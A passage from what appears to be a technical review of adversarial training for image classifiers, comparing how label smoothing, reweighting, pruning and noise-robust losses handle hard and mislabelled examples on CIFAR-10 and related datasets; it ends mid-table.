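In ordinary training, the hardest images are almost as useful as the easiest. But adversarial training on the hardest images alone, at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, gives a robust accuracy below the 10% expected from guessing. This shows that a network cannot learn robust classification from only the hardest images. It does not show that these images are useless when combined with easier ones.

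In a further test, replacing the labels of the 5,000 hardest images with random ones barely changed robust accuracy at the end of training (from 46.07% to 45.67%) but lowered standard accuracy from 86.82% to 82.31%. Removing the images altogether raised robust accuracy to 48.81%. The original labels therefore contributed almost nothing to robustness, although they did improve accuracy on unperturbed images.

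None of these experiments checked whether the hard images are correctly labelled, though the shuffling test provides some indirect evidence. Liu and colleagues noticed ambiguous and even mislabelled images among the hardest, and *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) suggests that wrong labels contribute to robust overfitting. However, randomising the hard images' labels lowered standard accuracy by 4.5 points, which should not have happened if most of the original labels had been wrong. Many of the hardest images are therefore probably labelled correctly, but some of the gain from removing them could still come from the mislabelled ones.

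### Softer labels for harder images

Removing images requires a cutoff, and the best one varies with the budget. Lee and colleagues therefore propose difficulty-proportional label smoothing (DPLS), which keeps every image but makes the labels of hard ones less certain. The labelled class of image i gets a target probability of

$$\lambda_i=1-(1-\lambda)\,s_i$$

and the other classes share the rest equally. The difficulty $s_i$ is the image's error count over the first 90 epochs, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and λ is the target for the hardest image. On CIFAR-10 they used λ = 0.5. The easiest image keeps a target of 1, while the hardest gets 0.5 for its labelled class and about 0.06 for each of the other nine.

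The gradient of the loss with respect to the labelled class's logit is $p_y-\lambda_i$, so the loss stops pushing that logit higher once $p_y$ reaches $\lambda_i$, which is 0.5 for the hardest image. The network can still learn from that image, but memorising its label with complete confidence does not reduce the loss further.

The table shows robust accuracy under A³ at a budget of 8/255. Pruning removes the hardest 10% of images, and uniform smoothing softens every label equally.

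| Dataset and method | Unmodified | Pruning | Uniform smoothing | DPLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain | 51.80 | 52.56 | 51.99 | 54.03 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 54.08 | 54.64 | 54.02 | 55.19 |
| CIFAR-100, plain | 27.36 | 28.05 | 27.67 | 29.33 |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 28.05 | 29.01 | 27.83 | 29.68 |
| SVHN, plain | 35.20 | 40.87 | 38.44 | 42.01 |
| SVHN, TRADES | 47.46 | 47.79 | 46.37 | 49.05 |
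| STL-10, plain | 33.12 | 33.15 | 32.05 | 34.75 |
| STL-10, TRADES | 33.16 | 34.91 | 33.99 | 36.06 |

DPLS gives the best result in every row. For plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, it leaves standard accuracy almost unchanged, at 87.13%. Uniform smoothing helps much less, although on CIFAR-10 it softens the labels by about the same amount on average, so most of the benefit comes from concentrating the smoothing on hard images. Robust accuracy also rose on the five hardest CIFAR-10 classes, from 35.98% to 39.44%.

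Lee and colleagues also tried other difficulty scores in plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy was 53.38% with EL2N and 52.73% with cross-entropy loss, compared with 54.03% with the error count. A gradient-based score can therefore identify images that benefit from softer labels, though less well than counting errors. Lee and colleagues did not test a margin score.

### When perturbation makes correct labels partly wrong

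Softer labels may also help because an attack can make an image more ambiguous. Dong, Liu and Shang argue in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that the original label is then partly wrong for the perturbed image.

Let P(y | x) be the true probability of the assigned label y for image x. They consider an attack that moves the image a distance ε in the direction that lowers this probability fastest, and prove that the true label distribution changes by at least

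$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\big(1-P(y\mid x)\big)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L}-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M$$

L limits how quickly the label probability can change near the image, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are the smallest and largest curvatures there. The first term grows with the budget and with the ambiguity of the original image. With the other quantities equal, it is 40 times as large for an image with a label probability of 0.6 as for one with 0.99. Adversarial training therefore probably creates the most label noise on ambiguous images.

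This noise differs from ordinary mislabelling. In the paper's example, an attack moves 10% of the true probability to other classes, which counts as at least 10% label noise in the training set, but the original class is still by far the most likely for every image. The harm comes from training the network to be certain when it should be 90% confident.

To test the idea, Dong, Liu and Shang attacked a set of CIFAR-10 images once and then used ordinary training on the fixed results. The network overfitted clearly at a budget of 16/255, but not on the original images or on images with much larger random noise. They then replaced the labels in adversarial training with a mixture of the original label and the predictions of a previously trained robust network. On CIFAR-10, the predictions made up 80% of the mixture. Accuracy under AutoAttack was:

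| Dataset | Original labels, best epoch | Original labels, last epoch | Mixed labels, best epoch | Mixed labels, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.35 | 41.42 | 49.05 | 48.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.79 | 19.75 | 26.36 | 26.24 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 17.20 | 15.40 | 18.29 | 18.39 |

The new labels almost eliminate robust overfitting and improve results at the best epoch. This fits the label-noise explanation but does not prove it, because soft labels discourage memorisation regardless of why the original labels are hard to fit.

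### Adding label noise on purpose

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) found in *NoiLIn* that adding label noise can reduce robust overfitting, which is surprising if label noise causes it. In each epoch, their method gives wrong labels to a randomly chosen share of the training images. The share starts at 5% and grows whenever robust accuracy on held-out images declines, up to 60% for plain adversarial training.

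They compared NoiLIn with label smoothing on CIFAR-10 using ResNet-18 and AutoAttack:

| Method | Best epoch | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 48.09 | 43.30 |
| Fixed label smoothing | 48.60 | 43.44 |
| Label smoothing that follows NoiLIn's schedule | 48.68 | 45.23 |
| NoiLIn | 48.74 | 47.93 |

On this network, NoiLIn's benefit is almost entirely in the last epoch, so it offers little that early stopping does not. On a larger network, it also raised best-epoch accuracy from 51.06% to 52.50%.

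Averaged over many epochs, random flips are equivalent to label smoothing, but smoothing was much less effective here, probably because the flips change every epoch, so the network never has a fixed set of labels to memorise. This would also explain why NoiLIn's noise can help while permanent noise harms. Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully explain the improvement. Because they flip labels at random regardless of difficulty, their results support the view that memorisation causes robust overfitting, but not specifically that hard examples cause it.

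### What this means for raising the weight of boundary examples

GAIRAT and MAIL both give extra weight to misclassified images, whereas Lee and colleagues improved robustness by removing such images. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* mentions that misclassified images far from the boundary could be discarded as outliers, but GAIRAT keeps them. Both methods also tend to introduce their weights around the time the learning rate drops, when networks start to memorise hard images.

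Lee and colleagues' method, DPLS, softens the labels of hard images. The most direct test of giving hard images less weight, rather than more, is a variant of DPLS that lowers their weight instead of softening their labels. This variant raised robust accuracy under the A³ attack from 51.80% to 53.20% for plain adversarial training and from 54.08% to 54.88% for TRADES. DPLS itself achieved higher robust and standard accuracy than the variant in both cases.

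Giving hard examples lower weights can also badly hurt robustness. Liu and colleagues weighted each image by $p_y$, the probability the network assigned to the image's label under attack. In a fast form of adversarial training, this raised AutoAttack accuracy from 44.48% to 46.15%. When Lee and colleagues tried the same rule in standard adversarial training, robust accuracy fell to 21.93%. One likely reason is that multiplying the cross-entropy gradient by this weight gives $p_y(1-p_y)$, the same form as the gradient of absolute error. Training with absolute error did very poorly on CIFAR-100 even without attacks. Lee and colleagues' own weights avoid this problem because they are based on errors counted over many epochs rather than the network's current confidence.

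Liu and colleagues also cite GAIRAT's weakness against stronger attacks as evidence that emphasising hard examples is wrong. That weakness is a good reason not to use GAIRAT, but it could come from how weighted cross-entropy affects the logits. Emphasising low-margin images is not always harmful, since SOVR does so through a different loss and improves accuracy under AutoAttack.

None of these experiments isolates correctly labelled images that the network classifies correctly by a small margin. Such images may still have features that survive an attack, in which case Lee and colleagues' memorisation argument would not apply to them. Hard images can also be useful before the network memorises them. When Liu and colleagues started training on the easiest images and gradually added harder ones, the extra data improved robustness only if they stopped training early.

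## How mislabelled examples score under each criterion

A wrong label usually gives an image a large gradient and a small or negative margin, so either criterion can give it more weight. Most of the evidence on margins comes from adversarial training, where Zhu and colleagues found that a low PGD step count κ is a good sign of a wrong label. The evidence on gradients comes only from ordinary training, where selecting images by gradient size can reduce accuracy to chance.

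### Why adversarial training leaves wrong labels exposed

A mislabelled image normally sits among correctly labelled images of its true class, so to fit the wrong label, a network has to change its prediction in a small region around that image. Ordinary training readily produces such regions. Adversarial training tends to remove them, because it trains the network to predict the true class throughout a box around each correctly labelled neighbour. Training on perturbed versions of the mislabelled image has the opposite effect, but its neighbours outnumber it.

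Zhu and colleagues illustrated this with 23 points in a plane, two of them mislabelled. Ordinary training formed an island of wrong predictions around each mislabelled point. With adversarial training, the islands shrank as the number of PGD steps increased and were gone at four steps. For photographs, the boxes of allowed perturbations around different images probably don't overlap, so the effect has to work through features the images share.

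The CIFAR-10 results fit this account. At random points close to mislabelled training images, the ordinary network's predictions became confident after about epoch 60, while the adversarially trained network's predictions stayed uncertain. By epoch 100, the ordinary network fitted wrong labels as often as correct ones, but the adversarially trained network still fitted them much less often. Wrong labels lowered standard test accuracy under adversarial training, but it showed no obvious decline late in training.

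In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) gave random labels to 15% of MNIST. An ordinary network fitted every label. An adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training images, nearly all of which (994) had random labels. But about 8,100 of MNIST's 60,000 training images had wrong labels, so the adversarially trained network must still have fitted most of the wrong labels.

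The training objective also affects whether a network fits wrong labels. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* replaced all the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones. Plain adversarial training failed to converge, but TRADES reached nearly 100% accuracy on the perturbed training images. TRADES includes an ordinary loss on the original images, which let the network memorise those first and then extend its predictions to the perturbed versions. Adding an ordinary loss to plain adversarial training and gradually phasing it out also let the network fit the random labels. A score that depends on the network not fitting wrong labels may therefore be less reliable with TRADES.

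Mislabelled images tend to lie close to the decision boundary even when the network has fitted their labels. In *The Missing Margin*, Theunissen, Mouton and Davel (2023) searched for the nearest boundary point to thousands of training images in ordinary networks, using only images whose given label the network had fitted. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, mislabelled images had much smaller margins than correctly labelled ones, probably because correctly labelled images of another class were nearby. Images they had replaced with random pixels also had small margins, although these images hardly affected accuracy on new images. A small margin can therefore indicate an unusual input as well as a wrong label.

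### The PGD step count compared with the loss

Methods for noisy labels commonly treat a large loss as a sign that an image may be mislabelled. Zhu and colleagues compared loss with κ in adversarial training on CIFAR-10, in separate tests with 20% symmetric noise and 40% pair-flipping noise. At five points in training, they rescaled both scores to between 0 and 1 and plotted their distributions for correctly and incorrectly labelled images.

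With symmetric noise, both loss and κ separated mislabelled examples from correctly labelled ones, but κ did so more cleanly. With pair flipping, the losses of the two groups overlapped heavily, while κ still separated them well.

A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose that a network has learned only how often each label occurs among images of a given true class, and predicts those frequencies:

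| Noise | Probability of the true class | Probability of a wrong label | Loss if the label is correct | Loss if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% symmetric | 0.80 | 0.022 | 0.22 | 3.81 |
| 40% pair flipping | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

Pair flipping gives all mislabelled images from a class the same wrong label, so the network assigns that label a high probability, and the losses of mislabelled and correctly labelled images move closer together. The true class still has the highest probability in both rows. The network's prediction for a mislabelled image therefore differs from its label before any attack, which gives the image κ = 0, while a correctly labelled image has κ of at least 1.

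By the same argument, much of κ's advantage may not need an attack. The sign of the ordinary margin, which indicates whether the network's prediction matches the label, would also separate the groups in this example. Zhu and colleagues compared κ only with the loss on unperturbed images, so their experiment does not show how much the attack contributes.

The plots may also understate how well the loss separates mislabelled examples from correctly labelled ones. Rescaling by the smallest and largest values means a few extreme losses can squeeze the rest into a narrow range without changing their order. Comparing error rates at the best cutoff for each score would have been fairer. The case for κ is stronger under pair flipping, where the overlap in losses has a clear explanation.

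### Rare images with correct labels

Correctly labelled images can also have a low κ. Zhu and colleagues found that images with high κ were typical of their class and easy to recognise, while those with low κ included oddly shaped digits and a deer against a confusing background. Among correctly labelled images with small losses, κ could still distinguish typical images from rare ones.

Sanyal and colleagues found the same ambiguity in the images that adversarially trained networks fail to fit. Some had wrong labels, but others belonged to rare subgroups within their class, such as an unusual kind of cat. Networks trained without adversarial examples memorised these rare images and recognised similar ones in the test set. As the researchers increased the perturbation budget in training, accuracy on unperturbed training images fell from 99.98% to 86.03%, and standard test accuracy from 95.25%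 to 81.62%. Treating every unfitted image as mislabelled would therefore discard information that helps standard accuracy.

To avoid this, Zhu and colleagues replace a label with the network's current prediction only when κ is below 2 and the loss is among the largest 20% in the batch, starting from epoch 40 of 120. A rare image with a low κ but a small loss keeps its label.

The condition on κ has less effect than it seems to. When κ = 1, the network predicts the given label before the attack, so replacing the label with the prediction changes nothing. In effect, the rule relabels images that are already misclassified before the attack and have a large loss. It can still relabel rare images incorrectly if they meet both conditions. The 20% cutoff also matches the experiment's noise rate, which would be unknown in most real datasets.

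The aim was to train a network that could classify new images correctly even if someone had attacked them. When all the new images were attacked, the network trained with relabelling classified more of them correctly than one trained adversarially on the same noisy data without relabelling. An ordinary network trained on correct labels was the most accurate on unattacked images, but its accuracy fell sharply once more than about a fifth of the images were attacked.

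### What a low κ means for GAIRAT

GAIRAT gives the largest weights to images with κ = 0, which the relabelling rule treats as possibly mislabelled. Zhu and colleagues note that GAIRAT's weighting assumes every label is correct.

The earlier example batch of 128 images, 32 of them with κ = 0, shows how much this assumption can matter. Suppose 13 images, about 10% of the batch, are mislabelled and all 13 have κ = 0. With λ = 0, each gets a weight of 2.67, so together they get 27% of the total weight. With λ = −1, they get 36%.

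If only 1% of the labels were wrong, one or two of the 32 images would be mislabelled, and nearly all the extra weight would go to difficult but correctly labelled examples. A value of κ that justifies raising an image's weight in a carefully labelled dataset can therefore be a reason to distrust its label in a noisy one.

This calculation uses the weight function and does not measure the effect on robust accuracy. The mislabelled images' share of the update could be even larger, because the weight multiplies a gradient that is already large for a confidently misclassified image.

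### How often a sampler visits wrong labels

Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026), in *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, derive a general version of this calculation for sampling in ordinary training. Let r be the share of N examples with wrong labels, and let a sampler pick example i in proportion to its score $s_i$. If $\bar s$ is the mean score of the whole dataset and $\bar s_{\text{wrong}}$ that of the mislabelled examples, the share of visits to wrong labels is

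$$Q=\sum_{i\ \text{mislabelled}}\frac{s_i}{N\bar s}=\frac{rN\,\bar s_{\text{wrong}}}{N\bar s}=r\,\frac{\bar s_{\text{wrong}}}{\bar s}$$

If 10% of examples are mislabelled and their mean score is four times the dataset average, they receive 40% of the visits. Because the dataset average includes the mislabelled examples, correctly labelled ones average only two-thirds of it. Mislabelled examples therefore score six times as high as correctly labelled ones on average.

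The formula depends only on averages, so it applies to gradient norms, margins and explicit loss weights. The GAIRAT calculation above is one example, with a relative mean weight of 2.67 or 3.57.

Horváth and colleagues tested gradient sampling on CIFAR-10 with two kinds of label errors. They changed the labels of either randomly chosen images or the images with the largest gradients in a separate network, which is close to the worst case for a gradient-based sampler. They added a tenth of the mean score to every score so that no image had a near-zero chance of selection, and applied the usual correction to keep the average update unchanged.

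| Wrong labels | Gradient sampler's visits to wrong labels | Accuracy, uniform sampling | Accuracy, gradient sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.70 | 90.81 |
| 10%, random images | 59% | 87.78 | 89.30 |
| 25%, random images | about 62% | 77.69 | 85.98 |
| 10%, longest gradients | 72% | 86.59 | 10.00 |
| 25%, longest gradients | 83% | 74.91 | 10.00 |

When the 25% of images with the longest gradients were mislabelled, 83% of the sampler's visits went to them, and accuracy ended at chance level. Most visits also went to mislabelled images when the label errors were random, yet the sampler did better than uniform sampling, so frequent visits to mislabelled images can't alone explain the collapse.

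The correction gives small weights to examples sampled often and large weights to those sampled rarely, which makes the results harder to interpret. Every gradient-sampling run diverged in the 25% worst-case test, which suggests unstable training more than gradual memorisation of wrong labels. GAIRAT's weights lack this correction, so the result does not predict how GAIRAT would behave.

### What pruning keeps

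Pruning by a high score is more directly harmful, because the discarded examples no longer contribute. Horváth and colleagues relate the damage to the score's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled example scores higher than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one. A value of 0.5 means the score does not distinguish the two groups, and 1 means every mislabelled example scores higher than every correctly labelled one.

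Suppose that a rule keeps the highest-scoring share φ of the dataset, and let c be the share of the whole dataset that is both mislabelled and kept. Every correct example in the kept subset outranks every mislabelled example outside it. Counting these pairs gives

$$(\varphi-c)(r-c)\;\le\;(1-A)\,r(1-r)$$

where A is the AUROC. Random selection keeps mislabelled examples in proportion, so on average c = φr, and the left side becomes φ(1 − φ)r(1 − r). A smaller c makes the left side larger. The subset therefore cannot be cleaner than a random one if

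$$A\;\ge\;1-\varphi(1-\varphi)$$

When a quarter of the examples are kept, this threshold is 1 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.8125, whatever the noise rate. Similarly, an AUROC below 0.1875 guarantees a subset at least as clean as a random one. Between the two values, the AUROC alone does not determine whether the subset is cleaner or noisier than a random one.

In the test with 25% worst-case errors, every loss-based score that Horváth and colleagues measured had an AUROC above 0.92. Keeping the top quarter left subsets with 77% to 87% of their labels wrong.

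EL2N scores mislabelled images much as the loss does. With ten classes, its value is always between 1.05 and 1.41 times $1-p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the given label. An image whose given label has almost no probability therefore scores higher than any image whose label has a probability above about 0.26. Most mislabelled images rank near the top unless the network has already memorised their labels.

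When 10% of CIFAR-10's training labels were randomly wrong, training on the quarter of images with the highest EL2N scores gave 27.5% test accuracy, compared with 81.8% for a random quarter. At most 40% of the high-EL2N subset could have been mislabelled, and the rest were correctly labelled but hard. With no wrong labels, the EL2N subset reached 83.6% and the random one 87.8%, so the wrong labels caused most of the drop in accuracy, rather than the difficulty of the images. This fits Paul and colleagues' finding that the best images to keep are further from the top of the EL2N ranking when some labels are wrong.

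A margin score can exclude almost all wrong labels if it is used to keep the images with large margins. AUM (area under the margin) averages an image's logit margin over training, and the version tested here keeps the images with the highest averages. With 25% worst-case errors, only 0.1% of the labels in its subset were wrong. Keeping the images with the smallest margins instead would fill much of the subset with mislabelled images. But AUM's subset consisted mostly of easy images, and on clean data it reached only 80.6% accuracy, about seven points below random selection.

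### Scoring by disagreement between networks

Horváth and colleagues look for images that are informative but not consistently hard. They briefly train three small networks on the noisy data and rank all the images by loss in each network, from near 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. A mislabelled image tends to rank near 1 in all three, while the rank of an image near the decision boundary varies between networks.

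They propose two scores. Disagreement-regularized importance sampling (DR-IS) uses the variance of an image's ranks. Total rank variance (TRV) uses the mean rank $\bar\rho$:

$$\text{DR-IS}=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}(\rho_k-\bar\rho)^2,\qquad \text{TRV}=\bar\rho\,(1-\bar\rho)$$

TRV is largest for images of middling difficulty and small at both ends. These examples show how the scores differ:

| Example | Ranks in the three networks | DR-IS | TRV |
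|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Near the boundary | 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.042 | 0.25 |
| Mislabelled | 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Mislabelled, but one network disagrees | 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.056 | 0.14 |

In the CIFAR-10 tests, the cutoff for keeping a quarter of the images was about 0.02 for DR-IS and 0.24 for TRV, so only DR-IS would keep the last example. This makes TRV the better pruning rule in most of the tests.

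For sampling, the mislabelled images' mean score relative to the dataset average matters more, and DR-IS does better on that measure. With 25% worst-case errors, the ratio was 0.44 for DR-IS and 0.69 for TRV. TRV gives every group of images a fairly high average score, so it reduces the sampling of mislabelled images less.

Both scores need to use ranks rather than raw losses, because a mislabelled image's losses might vary a lot across the three networks (for example, 8, 10 and 12) even though the image is among the hardest in each. When Horváth and colleagues selected by the variance of the losses instead of the ranks, more than half of the selected labels were wrong, compared with 7% for DR-IS.

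The table shows test accuracy after pruning CIFAR-10 to a quarter of its size. The last two columns use CIFAR-10N, in which people relabelled every training image. One set of labels uses the majority vote of three annotators, and the other uses a wrong label whenever at least one of them gave one.

| Images kept | Correct labels | 10% wrong, random | 25% wrong, longest gradients | 9% wrong, human majority | 40% wrong, human worst |
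|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.78 | 81.84 | 74.66 | 83.38 | 62.30 |
| Highest EL2N | 83.58 | 27.53 | 9.39 | 47.99 | 5.36 |
| Largest average margin (AUM) | 80.60 | 82.86 | 79.69 | 78.18 | 76.92 |
| Highest DR-IS | 87.34 | 85.98 | 81.86 | 84.32 | 71.37 |
| Highest TRV | 86.42 | 87.13 | 85.93 | 86.54 | 66.79 |

The human labels are the most useful test, because their errors follow real confusions between classes. Before training the final networks, Horváth and colleagues recorded their predictions that EL2N would do worse than random selection and that TRV would do better. Both predictions held for both sets of labels. In the worst set, 92% of the labels in the EL2N subset were wrong, and the network trained on it learned people's consistent mistakes and scored below the 10% expected from guessing.

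AUM performed best on the worst human labels, 5.6 points ahead of DR-IS. The rank scores perform poorly at such high noise rates because they cannot distinguish consistently hard images from consistently easy ones. AUM also outperformed TRV on synthetic errors when the rule kept three-quarters of the data and at least a quarter of the labels were wrong.

Both gradient and margin rules did worse than random selection on Food-101, a dataset of food photographs in 101 classes whose labels are often ambiguous rather than plainly wrong. Each rule kept half the images. A random half gave 82.7% accuracy, while AUM scored 4.9 points lower and EL2N 8.4 points lower. DR-IS matched random selection, and TRV was 1.3 points below it. AUM appears to have discarded many difficult but useful images as if their labels were wrong. After Horváth and colleagues deliberately mislabelled a further 25% of the images,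 AUM was the best rule at 75.6%, compared with 70.7% for random selection. A margin rule is therefore more useful when low-margin images are mislabelled than when they are merely ambiguous.

### Sampling results and costs

DR-IS sampling raised CIFAR-10 accuracy over uniform sampling by about 2.6 points when 10% of the labels were randomly wrong and 9.3 points when 25% were. With worst-case label errors, the gains were 2.7 and 9.6 points. By the end of training, the networks had fitted 8% to 17% of the wrong labels under DR-IS, compared with 56% to 97% under uniform sampling.

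Early stopping also achieves much of this gain. DR-IS was only 1.6 to 2.9 points ahead of the best epoch of uniform training, chosen using the test set. On the worst human labels, DR-IS reached 76.1%, which was higher than uniform training's 63.7% at the end but lower than its 77.0% at the best epoch. Choosing the epoch on the test set favours the baseline, though, and DR-IS does not need a clean set of images to decide when to stop.

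DR-IS keeps the same average update as uniform sampling, so its benefit must come from how training proceeds over a limited number of steps. Horváth and colleagues suggest that wrong labels are harder to memorise when they are sampled rarely, even with larger weights. The gradient-sampling results don't fully fit this explanation, because memorisation of random label errors also stayed low when they were sampled often with small weights.

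The large weights can make training unstable. Some DR-IS runs collapsed in the first epoch when the learning rate did not increase gradually at the start. Increasing the rate over five epochs prevented this with almost no loss of accuracy.

On clean data, DR-IS sampling lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 93.7% to 92.5%. Pruning with TRV lowered accuracy by 1.4 points compared with keeping a random quarter of the data, although on CIFAR-100 it raised accuracy by 2.4 points. Training the three small networks added 2% to 4% to the computation. The scores have to come from early in training, before the small networks memorise the wrong labels. With eight networks, 10% of the selected labels were wrong when the scores came from epoch 20 and 32% when they came from epoch 100.

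The noise rate need not be known in advance. Horváth and colleagues flag an image as suspect if all three networks give its label a probability below one half. With 25% worst-case errors, this rule flagged 23% of the images, and 88% of those were mislabelled. These flags can be used in place of the true errors to estimate a score's AUROC and relative mean before the main training run.

Horváth and colleagues did not test any of these scores in adversarial training. The visit-share formula and the AUROC threshold would still hold there, because they depend only on counts of examples, but the measured scores and accuracies might not carry over. Adversarial training already fits fewer wrong labels than standard training, so DR-IS or TRV might help less. Both scores also favour images of uncertain difficulty, and even when the labels are correct, it is unclear whether emphasising these images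 helps or harms robust accuracy.

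## Methods that stop mislabelled examples from gaining weight

Mislabelled examples gain weight because they produce large losses. A method can prevent this by using a loss with smaller gradients for confident errors, leaving the largest losses out of the average, tracking each example over many epochs, or correcting the labels first. Label correction has the strongest results under attack when many labels are wrong. Tracking examples also works well with noisy labels, but most of the evidence comes from ordinary training.

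### Losses with small gradients for confident errors

As the earlier comparison of losses showed, confident errors have large gradients under cross-entropy but small ones under mean absolute error (MAE). Wang, Hua and colleagues (2019), in *IMAE for Noise-Robust Learning*, compared the two and proposed a third loss, improved MAE (IMAE). With p as the labelled class's probability, the sizes of the gradients at the logits are:

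| Loss | Size of gradient | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $2(1-p)$ | 1.98 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| MAE | $4p(1-p)$ | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| IMAE, T = 8 | $e^{Tp(1-p)}$ | 1.08 | 7.39 | 1.08 |

The parameter T controls how strongly IMAE favours uncertain examples. In ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong, the final results were:

| Loss | Test accuracy | Wrong labels fitted | Correct labels fitted |
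|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 63.3 | 75.0 | 96.2 |
| MAE | 66.9 | 8.1 | 74.3 |
| IMAE | 81.5 | 6.5 | 93.1 |

MAE fitted few wrong labels, but it also failed to fit a quarter of the correct ones. Wang, Hua and colleagues argue that MAE's weights vary too little, so all examples have nearly the same influence. But MAE's weights vary more than IMAE's by one measure, since an uncertain example has 25 times the gradient of a confident error under MAE and only seven times under IMAE. A better explanation, which also applies to MAE's failure on CIFAR-100, is that MAE almost ignores examples the network has yet to learn. IMAE's gradient never falls below 1, so the network can still learn from these examples.

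IMAE loses little accuracy on clean data. On CIFAR-10, it matched cross-entropy at 92.2%, while MAE was three points lower. On CIFAR-100, it lost 0.8 points on clean data but gained 1.5 points with 40% symmetric noise. It also gained 1.5 points on Clothing1M, a set of a million shopping photographs, about 38% of which are mislabelled.

None of these tests involved attacks, which lower p on correctly labelled images too. A loss that downweights images whose p is low after perturbation may therefore downweight the ones the network most needs to learn from. This probably explains why robust accuracy collapsed when Lee and colleagues weighted images by p.

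### A noise-robust loss inside TRADES

MAE's tolerance of wrong labels also has a theoretical basis. A loss is called symmetric if its values for all C possible labels add up to a constant A, whatever the prediction. If symmetric noise makes a share r of the labels wrong, the expected loss on an image with true label y is

$$(1-r)\,\ell(x,y)+\frac{r}{C-1}\sum_{j\ne y}\ell(x,j)=\Big(1-\frac{rC}{C-1}\Big)\ell(x,y)+\frac{rA}{C-1}$$

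With a symmetric loss, the noise shrinks the true loss and adds a constant, so the best classifier stays the same as long as the noise rate r is below (C − 1)/C, where C is the number of classes. For ten classes, the limit is 90%. Cross-entropy is not symmetric, because its values over all the labels don't add up to a constant.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Nrat*, put a symmetric loss into TRADES. Their method, noisy-robust adversarial training (NRAT), minimises

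$$\underbrace{\frac{\log p_y(x)}{\sum_j \log p_j(x)}}_{\text{normalised cross-entropy}}\;\underbrace{-\sum_k p_k(x)\log y_k}_{\text{reversed cross-entropy}}\;+\;\frac{\beta}{2}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\|p(x')\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x')\|p(x)\big)\Big]$$

where $y_k$ is the one-hot label, x′ is the perturbed input and β is 6. Normalising divides the cross-entropy by its total over all possible labels. For the earlier logits of 2, 1 and 0, losses of 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41 become 0.10, 0.33 and 0.57. The reversed term needs a fixed negative number in place of log 0, which makes it proportional to MAE.

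The label appears only in the first two terms, which use the unperturbed input. Chen and colleagues chose this design because the theory for asymmetric noise requires a classifier with almost no errors, and classifiers make many errors on perturbed images. Asymmetric noise is mislabelling between similar classes, such as cats and dogs. Their experiments partly support the choice. Adding the symmetric loss to MART, which uses labels at perturbed inputs, raised its best AutoAttack accuracy under symmetric noise but lowered it under asymmetric noise.

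They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and measured AutoAttack accuracy at the best and last epochs:

| Wrong labels | Plain, best | Plain, last | TRADES, best | TRADES, last | NRAT, best | NRAT, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.40 | 41.75 | 54.77 | 54.77 | 46.32 | 47.27 |
| 20%, symmetric | 46.04 | 29.18 | 54.67 | 37.99 | 55.38 | 48.70 |
| 40%, symmetric | 44.38 | 26.67 | 45.68 | 24.47 | 49.00 | 47.15 |
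| 20%, asymmetric | 46.40 | 38.99 | 50.68 | 48.10 | 53.08 | 48.55 |
| 40%, asymmetric | 42.83 | 35.68 | 47.67 | 38.91 | 49.62 | 37.42 |

With noisy labels, standard accuracy also fell late in training, which Chen and colleagues call "double overfitting". With 40% symmetric noise, TRADES dropped from 75.80% to 60.23% in standard accuracy, while NRAT dropped only from 79.00% to 75.87%. Zhu and colleagues had seen no obvious late decline in standard accuracy, perhaps because they trained for fewer epochs.

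NRAT's clearest benefit is at the last epoch under symmetric noise, where it beats TRADES by 11 to 23 points. At the best epoch, its lead is at most 3.3 points. With 40% asymmetric noise, it ends slightly below TRADES.

Some of the AutoAttack figures are hard to believe. NRAT's best AutoAttack accuracy is nine points higher with 20% symmetric noise than with clean labels, although its PGD accuracy is the same. Adding weight perturbation to NRAT reportedly gave 60.68% with 40% of the labels wrong, well above the 51.65% that RAAT reached on a similar network with clean labels. It is therefore uncertain how much robustness NRAT loses when the labels are clean. It is 8.5 points behind TRADES under AutoAttack but only 3.0 points behind under PGD, and its standard accuracy is slightly higher.

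Putting the symmetric loss directly into plain adversarial training failed. Standard accuracy fell below 30% while PGD accuracy exceeded 60%. True robust accuracy cannot exceed standard accuracy, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so the PGD attack must have been failing.

### Leaving out the largest losses

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Outlier Robust Adversarial Training*, keep the cross-entropy but change which losses count. Their method, ORAT, sorts the n losses at perturbed inputs from largest to smallest and minimises

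$$\frac{1}{k-m}\sum_{i=m+1}^{k}\ell_{[i]}$$

where $\ell_{[i]}$ is the i-th largest loss. The m largest losses drop out because they probably belong to outliers, and the n − k smallest drop out because the network already handles those examples well. Sorting the whole dataset at every step would be slow, so the algorithm learns two thresholds alongside the network. An example affects the network's parameters only if its loss lies between them.

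They tested the method with 10% to 40% symmetric and asymmetric noise. These are some of the results on CIFAR-10, using a small convolutional network and a budget of 8/255:

| Method | 20% symmetric, PGD | 20% symmetric, CW | 20% symmetric, AutoAttack | 40% asymmetric, PGD | 40% asymmetric, CW |
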